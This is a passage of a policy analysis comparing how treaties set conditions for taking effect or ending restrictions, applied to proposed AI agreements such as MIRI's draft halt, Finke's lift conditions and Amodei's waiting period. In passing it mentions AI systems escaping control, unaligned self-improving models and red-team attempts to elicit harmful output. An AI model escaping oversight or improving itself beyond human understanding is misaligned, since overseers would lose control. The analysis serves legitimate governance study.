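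Research on environmental treaties gives a similar but less sweeping result. Bernauer, in *On Commitment Levels and Compliance Mechanisms*, examined more than 200 global agreements concluded since 1950. Neither precise obligations nor monitoring and enforcement had a significant effect on how many states ratified. Offering members assistance did attract more ratifications, as did most kinds of dispute settlement procedure. Some design features therefore seem to matter, particularly those that make membership more valuable.

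Domestic politics in the narrow sense best explains the conduct of the United States. The Senate rejected the test ban, Congress disliked the North Korean deal, and a new president left the Iran deal. It explains the conduct of China, Russia and North Korea less well, because their leaders do not have to win over an independent legislature. Andersson Sundén and colleagues attribute China's delays to strategic calculation and to bargaining between the foreign ministry, the military and other agencies.

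A broader explanation based on interests covers these states too, but it is hard to disprove because any refusal can be taken as evidence that the promise was against the state's interests. It is most convincing where a government stated its objection beforehand, as India did, and weaker where the rules affected the decision, as they did when the US Senate approved the chemical weapons treaty.

### Thresholds and end dates

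Economists have studied how the number of ratifications a treaty requires affects states' willingness to join. Scott Barrett did much of the early work, which dealt with environmental treaties. He started from the fact that no authority can force a state to join or stay, so each member must be better off inside the treaty than outside it.

A membership threshold can help get countries to act when none would act alone. Suppose that each of 44 countries can cut its pollution at a cost of 10, and that each country's cut is worth 1 to every country, including itself. A country acting alone pays 10 and gains 1, so nobody acts, although each country would be better off by 34 if they all did. Suppose also that a treaty takes effect only with 20 members. Once exactly 20 have joined, each member gains 20 and pays 10. If any member left, the treaty would end and that member would lose its net gain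 of 10, so all 20 stay. The other 24 countries gain 20 each without paying anything.

In this example a threshold of 44 would be even better, because every country would gain 34 and none could benefit without cutting its own emissions. But if the cut cost just one country 50, that country would refuse and no country would gain anything. Kohnz (2006) finds the same trade-off in *Ratification quotas in international agreements*, using a model with two types of country and incomplete information. A higher quota means lower emissions if the agreement takes effect, but also a greater risk that it never does.

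Thresholds also reassure states that are unsure whether others will cooperate, as *Reaching for the Threshold* (2025) explains. They work like a fundraising drive that collects pledges only if the total reaches a target. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015) tested the idea in experiments where players voted on the membership requirement. In theory, players should choose the efficient number of members and then meet it, and the mechanism proved highly effective in the experiments.

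The test ban lacked the conditions that make thresholds work. The incentive to join is strongest for a state whose ratification would meet the threshold, and none of the nine holdouts could do that alone. The example also assumes that every country gains if enough others join, but some holdouts may prefer no treaty.

States can also deal with an uncertain future by giving an agreement an end date. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos 2019) draws on a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series, most of which were designed to end. States were more likely to limit an agreement's term when outside shocks could change who gained, or when nobody knew how the agreement would work in practice. An earlier test by Koremenos, *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, found that states also use end dates more when they are risk-averse.

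*Loosening the Ties that Bind* models states that learn from experience how an agreement divides its gains. The less certain they are about the division at the start, the more they want a short agreement with a planned renegotiation. Random variation in the results makes renegotiation less attractive, presumably because experience is then harder to interpret.

Koremenos gives the International Coffee Agreement of 1962 as one example. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their dominant share of exports, while many African producers were growing fast and wanted flexibility. A limited term made the quotas acceptable to both groups. Governments changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8%. The United States, which joined mainly to keep Latin American economies from collapsing during the Cold War, would probably have refused a permanent agreement.

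When an agreement has an end date, parties that value its terms have to negotiate to keep them. The whaling ban and the disarmament article set no such deadline. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had one in 1995, but the non-nuclear states agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely in return for promises. But an end date preserves cooperation only if the parties still want it. Members of the coffee agreements kept negotiating new ones, while the United States and Russia let New START lapse without a successor. Koremenos studied how long whole agreements last, so the findings apply only indirectly to conditions for lifting a single restriction.

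### Restraint without a met condition

Thakur and Krepon both criticise the test ban's entry-into-force clause, yet both think the treaty achieved much of its purpose. Writing in The Strategist, Thakur draws on the legal scholar Thomas Franck's argument that some norms exert a "compliance pull" on powerful states even without a binding obligation. India, for example, has never signed the treaty but has not tested since 1998. Thakur advises leaders to stop repeating that the treaty is not in force, because this could weaken the norm. Amending the treaty to require only 65 ratifications would be risky, since many states might not sign again.

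Krepon's 2016 Stimson Center article describes an outcome that gave each side part of what it wanted. The nuclear powers avoided a binding treaty, and the treaty's supporters got an end to those powers' tests.

Other agreements have influenced states they did not bind. France never joined the 1963 ban on atmospheric nuclear tests, but it stopped such tests after Australia and New Zealand took it to the International Court of Justice in 1973. Johnson reports that the two countries argued that the treaty was so widely accepted that it had become customary law.

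The argument fits the other cases unevenly. North Korea kept its plutonium freeze for eight years while the promised reactors remained unfinished. The whaling ban affects how states behave because its review never produced new catch limits. Article VI is much weaker evidence, since the largest cuts in nuclear arsenals followed the end of the cold war.

Critics reply that governments can easily reverse such restraint. Within a month of losing its oil deliveries, North Korea announced that it would restart its plants. In October 2025, President Trump was able to order tests without withdrawing from any treaty. In August 2026, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned the General Assembly that resuming tests would "erode decades of restraint" and could set off an arms race, the Associated Press reported. The Arms Control Association says that no state is openly violating the test ban,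 but that very small explosions could escape detection.

The reply is sound, but entry into force would not have made the restraint permanent. A party could still leave the test ban with six months' notice. The United States left its missile defence treaty with Russia in 2002, and North Korea announced its departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, although both treaties were in force. Entry into force would delay a lawful test and allow inspections of suspicious sites, which would make it harder for a determined government to resume testing but would not prevent it.

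The threats made since 2025 are a harder test of the norm than the years after the cold war, when the major powers had little need for new designs. So far no government has carried out these threats.

### Triggers that were met

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set limits on industrial countries' greenhouse gas emissions, came close to stalling too. Article 25 required ratification by 55 parties to the UN climate convention, including industrial countries that together produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States accounted for 36.1% of those emissions and Russia for 17.4%.

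The Bush administration rejected the Kyoto Protocol in March 2001. The other industrial countries accounted for 63.9% of the emissions, so they could still reach the 55% required for entry into force, but only with Russia, since they had at most 46.5% without it. Russia used this position to bargain. In May 2004 the European Union agreed to terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and President Putin promised to speed up ratification. Russia ratified in November, and the protocol entered into force on 16 February 2005 without the United States.

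Article 25 of the Kyoto Protocol named no state, but its emissions threshold gave Russia a veto once the United States had refused to ratify. If the threshold had been 65%, the American refusal alone would have kept the protocol out of force, which supports the drafting explanation. Interests also mattered. The Europeans wanted the protocol enough to bargain for Russia's ratification and accept limits that the United States avoided, and in the test ban talks, several governments refused to be bound before their rivals were.

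The table compares Kyoto's trigger with four others that states met.

| Treaty | Ratifications required | Time from opening to entry into force | Major states missing at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Three named states | Less than three months | China, France |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Three named states and any 40 others | 20 months | China, France, India |
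| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Any 65 states | Just over four years | Russia |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | 55 states, with 55% of industrial countries' emissions | Almost seven years | United States |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Any 50 states | Just over three years | All nine nuclear-armed states |

A treaty can take effect even if it requires ratification by named states. The 1963 test ban treaty required the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom, which had negotiated it and wanted it. All five treaties took effect without at least one important state. China and France later joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and Russia joined the chemical weapons treaty, but the United States never ratified Kyoto and no nuclear-armed state has joined the prohibition treaty. A low threshold can help a treaty take effect, but it brings in the holdouts only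 if staying outside puts them at a disadvantage.

Meeting a trigger doesn't guarantee results either. The Kyoto Protocol met its conditions and took effect, but Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011, and by 2012, when the first limits ended, the world's carbon dioxide emissions were about 50% higher than in 1990. An amendment set new limits for 2013 to 2020 and needed acceptance by 144 parties, three quarters of the total. No single state could block it, but few governments hurried to accept it, and it entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered.

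### The cases under the four questions

In most of the stalled cases, a government that was content with the default could also withhold the missing step. Interests and drafting both matter, because a treaty's text determines which governments can block the condition by holding back. The North Korean deal is a partial exception, because both sides lost something by waiting, but each feared losing more by going first.

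The table includes Kyoto for comparison. It lists the Iran deal twice because lifting sanctions and restoring them had different triggers.

| Provision | Who must act? | What must happen? | Who certifies it? | What is the default? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disarmament, Article VI (1968) | Every party, but mainly the five nuclear-weapon states | Negotiations in good faith, with no date | Nobody | Arsenals remain | No talks under way in 2026 |
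| Whaling ban, paragraph 10(e) (1982) | Three quarters of the members voting | Adoption of new catch limits | The same members, with scientific advice | The ban stays | Limits still zero |
| North Korean reactors (1994) | North Korea and the US-led group, in turn | Verification of past plutonium production, then delivery of key components | The IAEA | No components | Cancelled in 2006 |
| Test ban, Article XIV (1996) | 44 named states | Ratification | The UN Secretary-General, as depositary | The treaty binds nobody | 35 of 44 |
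| Kyoto Protocol, Article 25 (1997) | Any 55 states, with 55% of industrial countries' emissions | Ratification | The UN Secretary-General, as depositary | The limits bind nobody | Met in 2005 |
| Iran deal, Transition Day (2015) | The EU and the United States | The Broader Conclusion, or eight years | The IAEA for the finding; nobody for the date | Sanctions stay until governments lift them | Date reached in 2023, but EU sanctions stayed |
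| Iran deal, snapback (2015) | One participant | A complaint, then 30 days without a vote to continue relief | The complaining state | After a complaint, UN sanctions return | Used in 2025; validity disputed |

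## 2023 to 2026: how AI proposals say restrictions would end

No treaty restricting frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) is in force. Everything below is a proposal except the European Union's AI rules, where the question was when restrictions should begin.

An early and well-known proposal set a minimum period instead of a condition. In March 2023, a widely signed open letter asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The developers did not stop. Most later proposals asked for restrictions that would last until some condition was met.

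### The superintelligence statement

The Future of Life Institute, the US non-profit behind the 2023 letter, published a much shorter statement on 22 October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all cognitive tasks. Under the statement, the prohibition should not end before two conditions are met: scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead. More than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. One signatory stressed in Asia Times that the statement called for a ban, not another temporary pause.

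Both conditions are matters of judgement, and the statement doesn't specify who would decide whether they had been met. Scientists could show consensus through a survey, a vote of national academies or the report of an international panel, and these might give different answers. Opinion polls, referendums or votes in legislatures could each measure public support, in one country or in all of them. The statement also doesn't specify who would impose and lift the ban, though presumably governments would do both.

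The ban stays unless someone decides to lift it. The phrase "not lifted before" makes the two conditions necessary but not sufficient, so a government could accept that both had been met and still keep the ban without contradicting the text. This is not a serious fault in a one-sentence appeal, but a treaty would have to settle whether the ban must end once the conditions are met.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

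A month later, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, published a draft agreement to show what such a prohibition could look like in practice. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban any training run using more than 10^24 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, had already taken about four times as many. The coalition would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence and keep all but small clusters of AI chips in monitored facilities.

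Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which they think could take decades. They suggest four conditions for lifting it:

- researchers in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have spent years successfully solving problems in the field;
- experts agree that methods for aligning superintelligence work;
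- strong controls exist against misuse and proliferation; and
- the world has a jointly monitored AI project that "proceeds with due caution".

World leaders might add other conditions, such as a solution to mass unemployment or to the concentration of power. Scher and colleagues describe the details as open to debate. The conditions appear in their explanation of the plan but not in MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter account from May 2026 that goes through the agreement article by article.

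An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would decide whether to lift the halt. Under Article XIV, an amendment would take effect when all council members agreed to it. Other parties could recommend amendments, but the council would not have to adopt them. Every party could attend a review conference held every three years, but its task would be to assess how the agreement is working.

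The training limits could also change without an amendment. A technical body would update definitions and thresholds, and either government could veto its changes. A threshold could therefore be raised without both governments' explicit agreement, which an amendment would require. In an emergency, the technical body's director could change key thresholds alone, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

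The same two governments would judge whether the four conditions had been met and vote on the result. The council could ask the technical body for advice, but no separate body would certify their judgment. If the governments disagreed, the halt would continue, because Article XV gives the agreement unlimited duration. Scher and colleagues intend this, and present the consensus rule as protection against short-term pressure to weaken the limits.

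A state could withdraw on 12 months' notice under the usual "extraordinary events" clause, but it would have to spend that year handing over or permanently disabling its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement goes beyond the withdrawal clauses they found in other treaties. Withdrawal would not end the restriction, because the state would still face sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes if there were credible evidence that it was working towards superintelligence.

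The institute's researchers had earlier proposed a different structure in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which If Anyone Builds It published online to accompany a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence. A 15-member council would decide most matters by majority. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would hold seats, and a conference of all the parties would elect the other ten members. A majority of the council could approve higher training thresholds, but any party could block an amendment by objecting. The November draft lets only two governments block amendments and gives each of them a veto over the thresholds, which no single state had in the earlier draft.

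### Whether the draft has an exit plan

Some critics of the draft want governments to slow AI development under joint supervision rather than halt it. They object that the institute's plan describes in detail how to stop development but includes very little about how to resume it, and that a longer halt gives governments more chances to pull out at a bad moment.

Defenders reply that the agreement creates a body with the power to change the rules. That body can judge safety cases (structured arguments that a particular system is safe) once developers can produce credible ones. They argue that tests written now would be falsely precise, because the people making the decision will know much more than anyone drafting today. Some critics answer that a body which approves development step by step is running the supervised slowdown these critics originally wanted.

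The reply answers the objection that nobody could end the halt. It does not specify what evidence would persuade both Washington and Beijing, which a government unsure about joining would probably want to know.

The critics' second and more difficult objection is that the draft could make its own conditions take longer to meet. Two of the four depend on progress in alignment research, which the critics think goes faster with more capable models to study and to use as assistants. The draft limits the size of new models and some of the research on them. But the technical body could authorise certain specialised training runs for safety purposes, and defenders expect that researchers who needed more computing power could apply for it.

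How much this matters depends on whether more capable models would help with alignment before they became dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that they would, arguing that early systems with human-level abilities might be unable to solve alignment quickly and might not be aligned or controllable themselves. They accept that a halt of about five years could reduce the risk substantially, but they want an agreement that allows a longer one, which leaders could end early.

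They also foresee an exit unrelated to the four conditions. If governments suspected a secret project, they might have to weigh the risk of leaving it unchecked against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

### Finke's survey of existing agreements

Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, has written the most detailed study of how an AI agreement might end. Finke first looked at nine comparable treaties and found that none has criteria for its own complete termination. The table shows what they have instead. It has eight entries because Finke treats the two ozone agreements as a pair.

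| Agreement | Planned duration | How a state can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | At least about 14 years | Two years' notice, with no reason needed; the treaty then ends for everyone |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years at first, indefinite since 1995 | Three months' notice, citing extraordinary events |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | Six months' notice, citing extraordinary events |
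| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | Three months' notice, citing extraordinary events |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, 1985, and Montreal Protocol, 1987 | No end date | One year's notice, after an initial period |
| Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, 1991 | 15 years, with a five-year extension | Six months' notice, citing extraordinary events |
| Paris Agreement on climate change, 2015 | No end date | One year's notice, starting three years after entry into force |
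| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Unlimited | 12 months' notice, but not while the state is in an armed conflict |

These clauses mainly cover states that want to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose. Besides the North Korean and US withdrawals already described, Japan gave notice under the naval treaty, and the United States has invoked the Paris Agreement's withdrawal clause twice.

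Finke thinks the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty is perhaps the nearest match to an AI agreement, because it set detailed technical limits and had elaborate ways to check them. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is also similar, because both sides gave up a possible military advantage by limiting future technology as well as existing systems. The naval treaty set numerical limits on ships that nobody had yet built, much as an AI agreement might limit future training runs. Finke's recommendation draws on the Vienna Convention, under which governments unsure what to do about the ozone layer first committed to research and left binding cuts for later.

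### Four tests for a lift condition

Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed the agreement, which caps the computing power used to train any one AI system, and that some states outside it have a smaller but real capacity to build frontier AI. The signatories cannot switch off one another's data centres, so they comply mainly to protect their reputations. They would relax the agreement by raising the cap in steps, and a high enough cap would in effect end it.

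A good lift condition should then do well on four measures.

- Accuracy: it is met only when the risks really have been dealt with. This has to hold even though companies with money at stake will try to satisfy the wording, and others may try to keep the limits after they have stopped being useful.
- Verifiability: everyone can tell whether it has been met, and trusts the evidence.
- Preservation of sovereignty: a government that changes its mind about the risks or benefits still has a plausible way out.
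- Precedent: something similar has worked in an earlier agreement.

Accuracy and verifiability tend to conflict, since progress in research is hard to measure. Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The ranking assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s and expect large economic gains from AI. Less worried governments would care more about the other three.

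The next table gives Finke's grades for seven kinds of condition.

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lift condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
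| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions specified later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

The grades are one person's judgement, and some are debatable. A fixed time limit scores low on accuracy because it expires whether or not anyone is ready. Developers who expected the limit to lapse could spend its last years preparing for a rapid expansion, and anyone with an interest in the outcome would know when to lobby.

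The high verifiability rating for an absence of incidents seems too generous. Finke notes that it can be unclear whether an AI system, its user or its manufacturer caused a harm. One database lists 370 AI-related incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. Someone who wanted to keep the restrictions could also cause an incident deliberately. Even a good record under the restrictions would provide little evidence of what would happen without them.

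A jointly run global project is also one of MIRI's four conditions. It would let its members spend more on safety without fear of being overtaken, but it might need more cooperation than states have ever achieved. If the condition required a particular state to take part, that state could keep the agreement in force by staying out of the project.

### Why preparedness is hard to define

Progress in preparedness is the only condition that Finke grades high on accuracy. It covers safety research and society's ability to cope with the effects of AI, from cyberattacks to job losses. Finke describes several ways to turn it into a test.

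Signatories could appoint a council of experts to approve each relaxation. They might ask the council to estimate the chance of a catastrophe such as human extinction over the next 25 years, with and without the agreement. But a government might reject the answer because it worried more about unemployment than about AI systems escaping control, or because it was more or less cautious than the council. Some governments might foresee this and refuse to join.

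The council could instead judge whether researchers had solved a list of specific problems, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. One problem might be to prove that a system cannot produce harmful output, or to prove an upper limit on the probability that it will. Many developers think such proofs are out of reach for useful AI systems.

Another candidate condition is a test by paid attackers. In one trial that Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a system produce harmful content, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. The system would have met a condition based on the first test but not one based on the second.

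A third approach requires a capable model whose outputs researchers can explain completely in terms of concepts people understand. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure this. Governments could also require each signatory to submit a plan for dealing with advanced AI at home and abroad. It would be easy to check that a signatory had submitted a plan, but that would not show that the plan was good. Finke does not recommend any of these as sufficient by itself.

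### Five years to agree on the conditions

Finke recommends starting the restrictions now and specifying the conditions for lifting them later, because nobody can yet write accurate ones. The agreement would run for five years, during which the members would set up an organisation to propose the conditions. These would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the members had not accepted any conditions after five years, they could agree to extend the agreement for two more years or terminate it.

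The same organisation would later decide whether the conditions had been met, but it could not impose them. Finke wants the members to approve the conditions because some governments will worry more about AI than others, and an organisation acting alone might set ones that were too lax or too strict. If unanimity seemed unlikely, the agreement could name a smaller group of members whose approval would be enough.

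Finke's agreement appears to lapse if the members do nothing, since it is meant to end after five years and an extension needs their consent. MIRI's draft has the opposite default. Finke's paper doesn't specify whether the members could extend the agreement a second time. Once they had accepted a set of conditions, the cap would presumably stay in place by default until the organisation found that the conditions had been met.

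A member could also withdraw after extraordinary events, on four months' notice. Finke derived this period from a scenario in which a state outside the agreement obtains enough chips to match the leading members and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest frontier data centre build so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice at once would be free of the cap by the time the rival data centre was ready. Faster construction would call for a shorter period. About 28% of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study by Koremenos and a co-author had notice periods shorter than four months. Finke would omit the clause if no outside state could realistically catch up.

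Finke also suggests that an agreement could avoid lift conditions altogether by prohibiting systems with specified abilities, such as copying themselves without human help, instead of capping computing power. A cap needs adjusting because computing power is only a rough proxy for danger. But nobody has yet defined the prohibited abilities in a way that developers could not evade.

### Amodei's waiting period

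Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, opposes a pause but has proposed a restriction that ends by itself. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a US law on frontier AI that would include a "speed limit". After training a model with significantly greater capabilities, a company would have to wait before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. The limit is meant to prevent what Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without people taking part or understanding the result.

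The wait would initially be perhaps 60 to 90 days, after which the restriction would lapse without anyone having to find the model safe. The main judgement would come at the start, when somebody decided whether a model was "significantly" more capable than earlier ones. The proposal would also let a qualified agency lengthen the wait substantially, in a passage that Lifland (2026) quotes in full in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*.

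Other parts of the plan have no time limit. The government could block a model's release or its use inside the company if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei also discusses blocking models that pass certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". Those improvements would be the condition for lifting the block, and somebody would have to judge whether it had been met.

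Anthropic has begun a smaller version of the waiting period. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on improving future ones. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment, and said it would wait longer if necessary. Both steps are voluntary, and Anthropic can reverse them.

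Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and used its model to estimate how much time the measures would gain. His estimates are medians with wide uncertainty. The figures for the waiting periods assume that companies apply the rule throughout the coming acceleration in AI research.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
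|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Under the same model, Anthropic's six-week delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research inside the company continues during the delay. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

Lifland supports a waiting period but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The United States has a much shorter lead than that over China, so Lifland wants it to pause AI research as soon as possible and seek an agreement with Beijing. It would resume research only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race to superintelligence regardless, and it would then go as slowly as it could without losing. This is also a lift condition. The US government would impose the pause, which would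 continue until the same government decided that China's behaviour justified ending it.

### The EU's change from a condition to fixed dates

The European Union has faced a similar choice between a condition and a date in deciding when new rules should start. Its AI Act of 2024 places special requirements on high-risk systems, such as those that assess whether a person is creditworthy. These were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but by late 2025 it was clear that many of the technical standards companies would use to comply would not be ready in time.

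In November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed to make the start of the requirements depend on the standards. According to Agent Liability EU, a website on AI law, the trigger would be a Commission decision that adequate compliance tools existed. Without that decision, the requirements would still apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The proposal combined a condition with backstop dates, as the Iran deal did for Transition Day.

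The European Parliament and the member governments dropped the condition and kept the dates. A parliamentary spokesperson told Out-Law, a legal news service, that they hoped fixed dates would be clearer and more predictable. Under the Commission's version, the Commission would have had to judge whether the standards were good enough, and a company could not have known when its obligations would begin until the Commission acted.

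Both institutions formally adopted the change in June 2026, according to Leaseurope, a leasing industry association. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, the official announcement of the governments' final approval, says they prioritized this part of the package because the August deadline was close.

The lawmakers still wanted the standards to come first, and Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives that as a reason for the postponement. The lawmakers moved the dates back far enough that the standards should be ready, but the requirements will now apply whether or not the standards are ready, unless the dates are changed again. The original date of August 2026 was also fixed in law, and the lawmakers replaced it less than two months before it arrived.

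## What the treaty record implies for AI sunset clauses

EU lawmakers could replace a condition with dates because they control their own legislation. Governments that signed an international agreement on AI would need one another's consent to amend it, so they would have to settle at the start who decides when a restriction ends and what happens if nobody decides. Stalled treaties suggest eight remedies, most of which solve one problem by giving somebody else a veto.

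### A threshold in place of unanimity

A single holdout cannot stop an agreement that takes effect once enough states have joined. Koplow points out that the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which has 125 parties, would still not be in force under the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty's rule, because China, France and North Korea are among the states that never joined. Many governments also join late. Germany entered the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975, Japan in 1976, Spain in 1987 and Brazil in 1998.

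Bringing an AI agreement into force once a set number of states ratify it would work badly, because so few countries train frontier models. An agreement that any 60 governments could bring into force might start without the United States or China and restrict almost nobody. Drafters could count computing power instead, as the Kyoto Protocol counted emissions. But if the agreement required ratification by states hosting 80% of the world's advanced AI chips, any state hosting more than 20% could block it. A low enough threshold would remove that veto but might let the agreement start without a major competitor.

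A treaty can also stall when it needs ratification by states that hold a set share of an industry. A 1973 convention on pollution from ships needed 15 states with half the world's merchant tonnage. By 1976, Koplow reports, only three states had ratified it, with less than 1% of the tonnage. After a series of tanker accidents, governments wrote a protocol in 1978 that let states accept the rules on oil first and gave them several more years to prepare for the rules on chemicals. The combined treaty entered into force in 1983. An AI agreement could similarly begin with a rule that is easy to comply with, such as reporting large training runs, and add the cap on computing power later.

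The same choice arises when a restriction is due to end. One condition Finke considers is that each signatory submit a plan for dealing with advanced AI. Members of the Paris Agreement owed new national climate plans in February 2025, but by September only 57 of 194 had submitted one. Requiring a plan from every member would let the slowest government keep the cap in place for all the others.

### A waiver for willing states

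A waiver like the one in the Treaty of Tlatelolco lets a state accept an obligation without waiting for every required member. The United States could declare that a cap would bind it as soon as China accepted, whatever smaller states did. Koplow expects this kind of bargaining under a test ban waiver and suggests that the United States might wait for Russia and China but not for North Korea.

Waivers work best for duties that a government would lose little by performing alone, such as keeping records of AI chips or protecting models from theft. But a state that accepts a cap on training early may fall behind. Fear of falling behind also led negotiators to write the test ban's list of 44 states. A waiver would therefore probably lead to early reporting but little early restraint on training.

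A waiver is much less suitable for ending a restriction. A state that can waive, for itself, the condition for lifting a restriction has in effect a right to leave, which is roughly what Iceland's reservation gave it on whaling. If the main danger is an AI system that could cause harm anywhere, one state's early exit could remove most of the protection for everyone else.

### An independent certifier

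Governments have sometimes let an outside official's report end sanctions, and Galbraith (2015) gives two examples in *Ending Security Council Resolutions*. In 1995 the Security Council decided that certain sanctions would end a fixed time after the UN Secretary-General reported that Bosnia, Croatia and Serbia had signed the Dayton peace accords. In 1999 it tied the end of some sanctions on the Taliban to a report that they had handed over Osama bin Laden. Neither arrangement appears to have needed another vote.

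Both conditions were events that anyone could observe, whereas an AI certifier would have to make a scientific judgement. Galbraith argues that the more likely a decision-maker is to act arbitrarily, the firmer its standard should be. An official with no stake in the result can have wide discretion, but a single government should have to meet a stricter test. A panel of AI experts would probably fall between them, since many of the best-qualified people have worked for the companies concerned.

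Governments would then compete to control the appointments. At the International Atomic Energy Agency, 13 of the 35 board seats go to states with advanced nuclear technology and the full membership elects the rest, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of five security agreements. The board chooses the director general by a two-thirds majority, subject to the membership's approval. An AI body built this way would give states with advanced AI influence over certification but no formal veto. Its members should also keep their seats until governments appoint successors, because the panel meant to monitor Iran's restored sanctions never had any members.

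The panel's finding should take effect without a vote to approve it. Whaling scientists completed their method in 1994, but governments kept the final decision and never used the method. Governments may resist giving up the final decision, so one compromise is for the finding to take effect after 90 days unless two thirds of the members reject it. They could then still stop a bad finding.

### A backstop date

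States may refuse to accept a restriction unless they know it will end. A backstop date gives them that assurance, but it may arrive before the danger has passed.

Drafters could reduce this risk by setting a deadline for deciding whether to lift the restriction, instead of one for lifting it. The panel would have to publish a finding for or against lifting by that date, and a reserve panel would take over if it did not. The whaling ban had a deadline for its review but no consequence for missing it.

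If the backstop lifts something, it should do so automatically, unlike the date for ending the EU's sanctions on Iran. The date should also be counted from the agreement's entry into force. START II, a US-Russian treaty of 1993, required the two countries to destroy weapons by 2001 and 2003. Ratification took so long that they signed a protocol in 1997 to move the dates, and the protocol also needed legislative approval. Koplow notes that neither the treaty nor the protocol took effect.

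### Expiry unless renewed

Under this remedy, the restriction ends on a set date unless the members vote to keep it. This prevents an outdated limit from surviving through inertia and makes hesitant governments more willing to join. Galbraith makes a similar argument about the Security Council, where a permanent member is more likely to allow a measure it has doubts about if it can end that measure later. The drawback is that anyone who wants the restriction gone only has to withhold consent.

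The UN Security Council's sanctions on North Korea have no end date, but the panel of experts that monitored them needed regular renewal. When the Council considered renewing the panel in March 2024, Russia apparently proposed that the sanctions should also lapse unless the Council renewed them every year, according to Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Vote on Panel of Experts Mandate Renewal* (2024). The United States opposed the proposal, as the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel* reports, and the draft resolution left it out.

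On 28 March Russia vetoed the panel's renewal. Thirteen members had voted for it, and China abstained. The panel lost its mandate, but the sanctions stayed in force. If the Council had accepted annual renewal for the sanctions, one veto could have ended them as well.

### How changing the default moves the veto

A permanent member of the UN Security Council can keep a measure in force by vetoing its termination, a power Galbraith calls the "reverse veto", a term borrowed from the lawyer David Caron. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States could use it to prevent any easing of UN sanctions on Iraq. If a measure instead expires each year unless the Council renews it, permanent members lose this power, but any of them can veto renewal.

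The same happens in any agreement that needs more than a simple majority to change what happens by default.

| Votes needed | If the restriction stays by default | If the restriction lapses by default |
|---|---|---|
| All members | Any one member can keep it | Any one member can end it |
| Two thirds | Just over a third can keep it | Just over a third can end it |
| Simple majority | Half can keep it | Half can end it |

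If a simple majority decides, the default matters only in a tie. But the restriction could then be lifted and reimposed as the majority changed, as the whaling ban might have been between 2006 and 2018. The United States and China are also unlikely to let other states outvote them on something they consider vital to their security.

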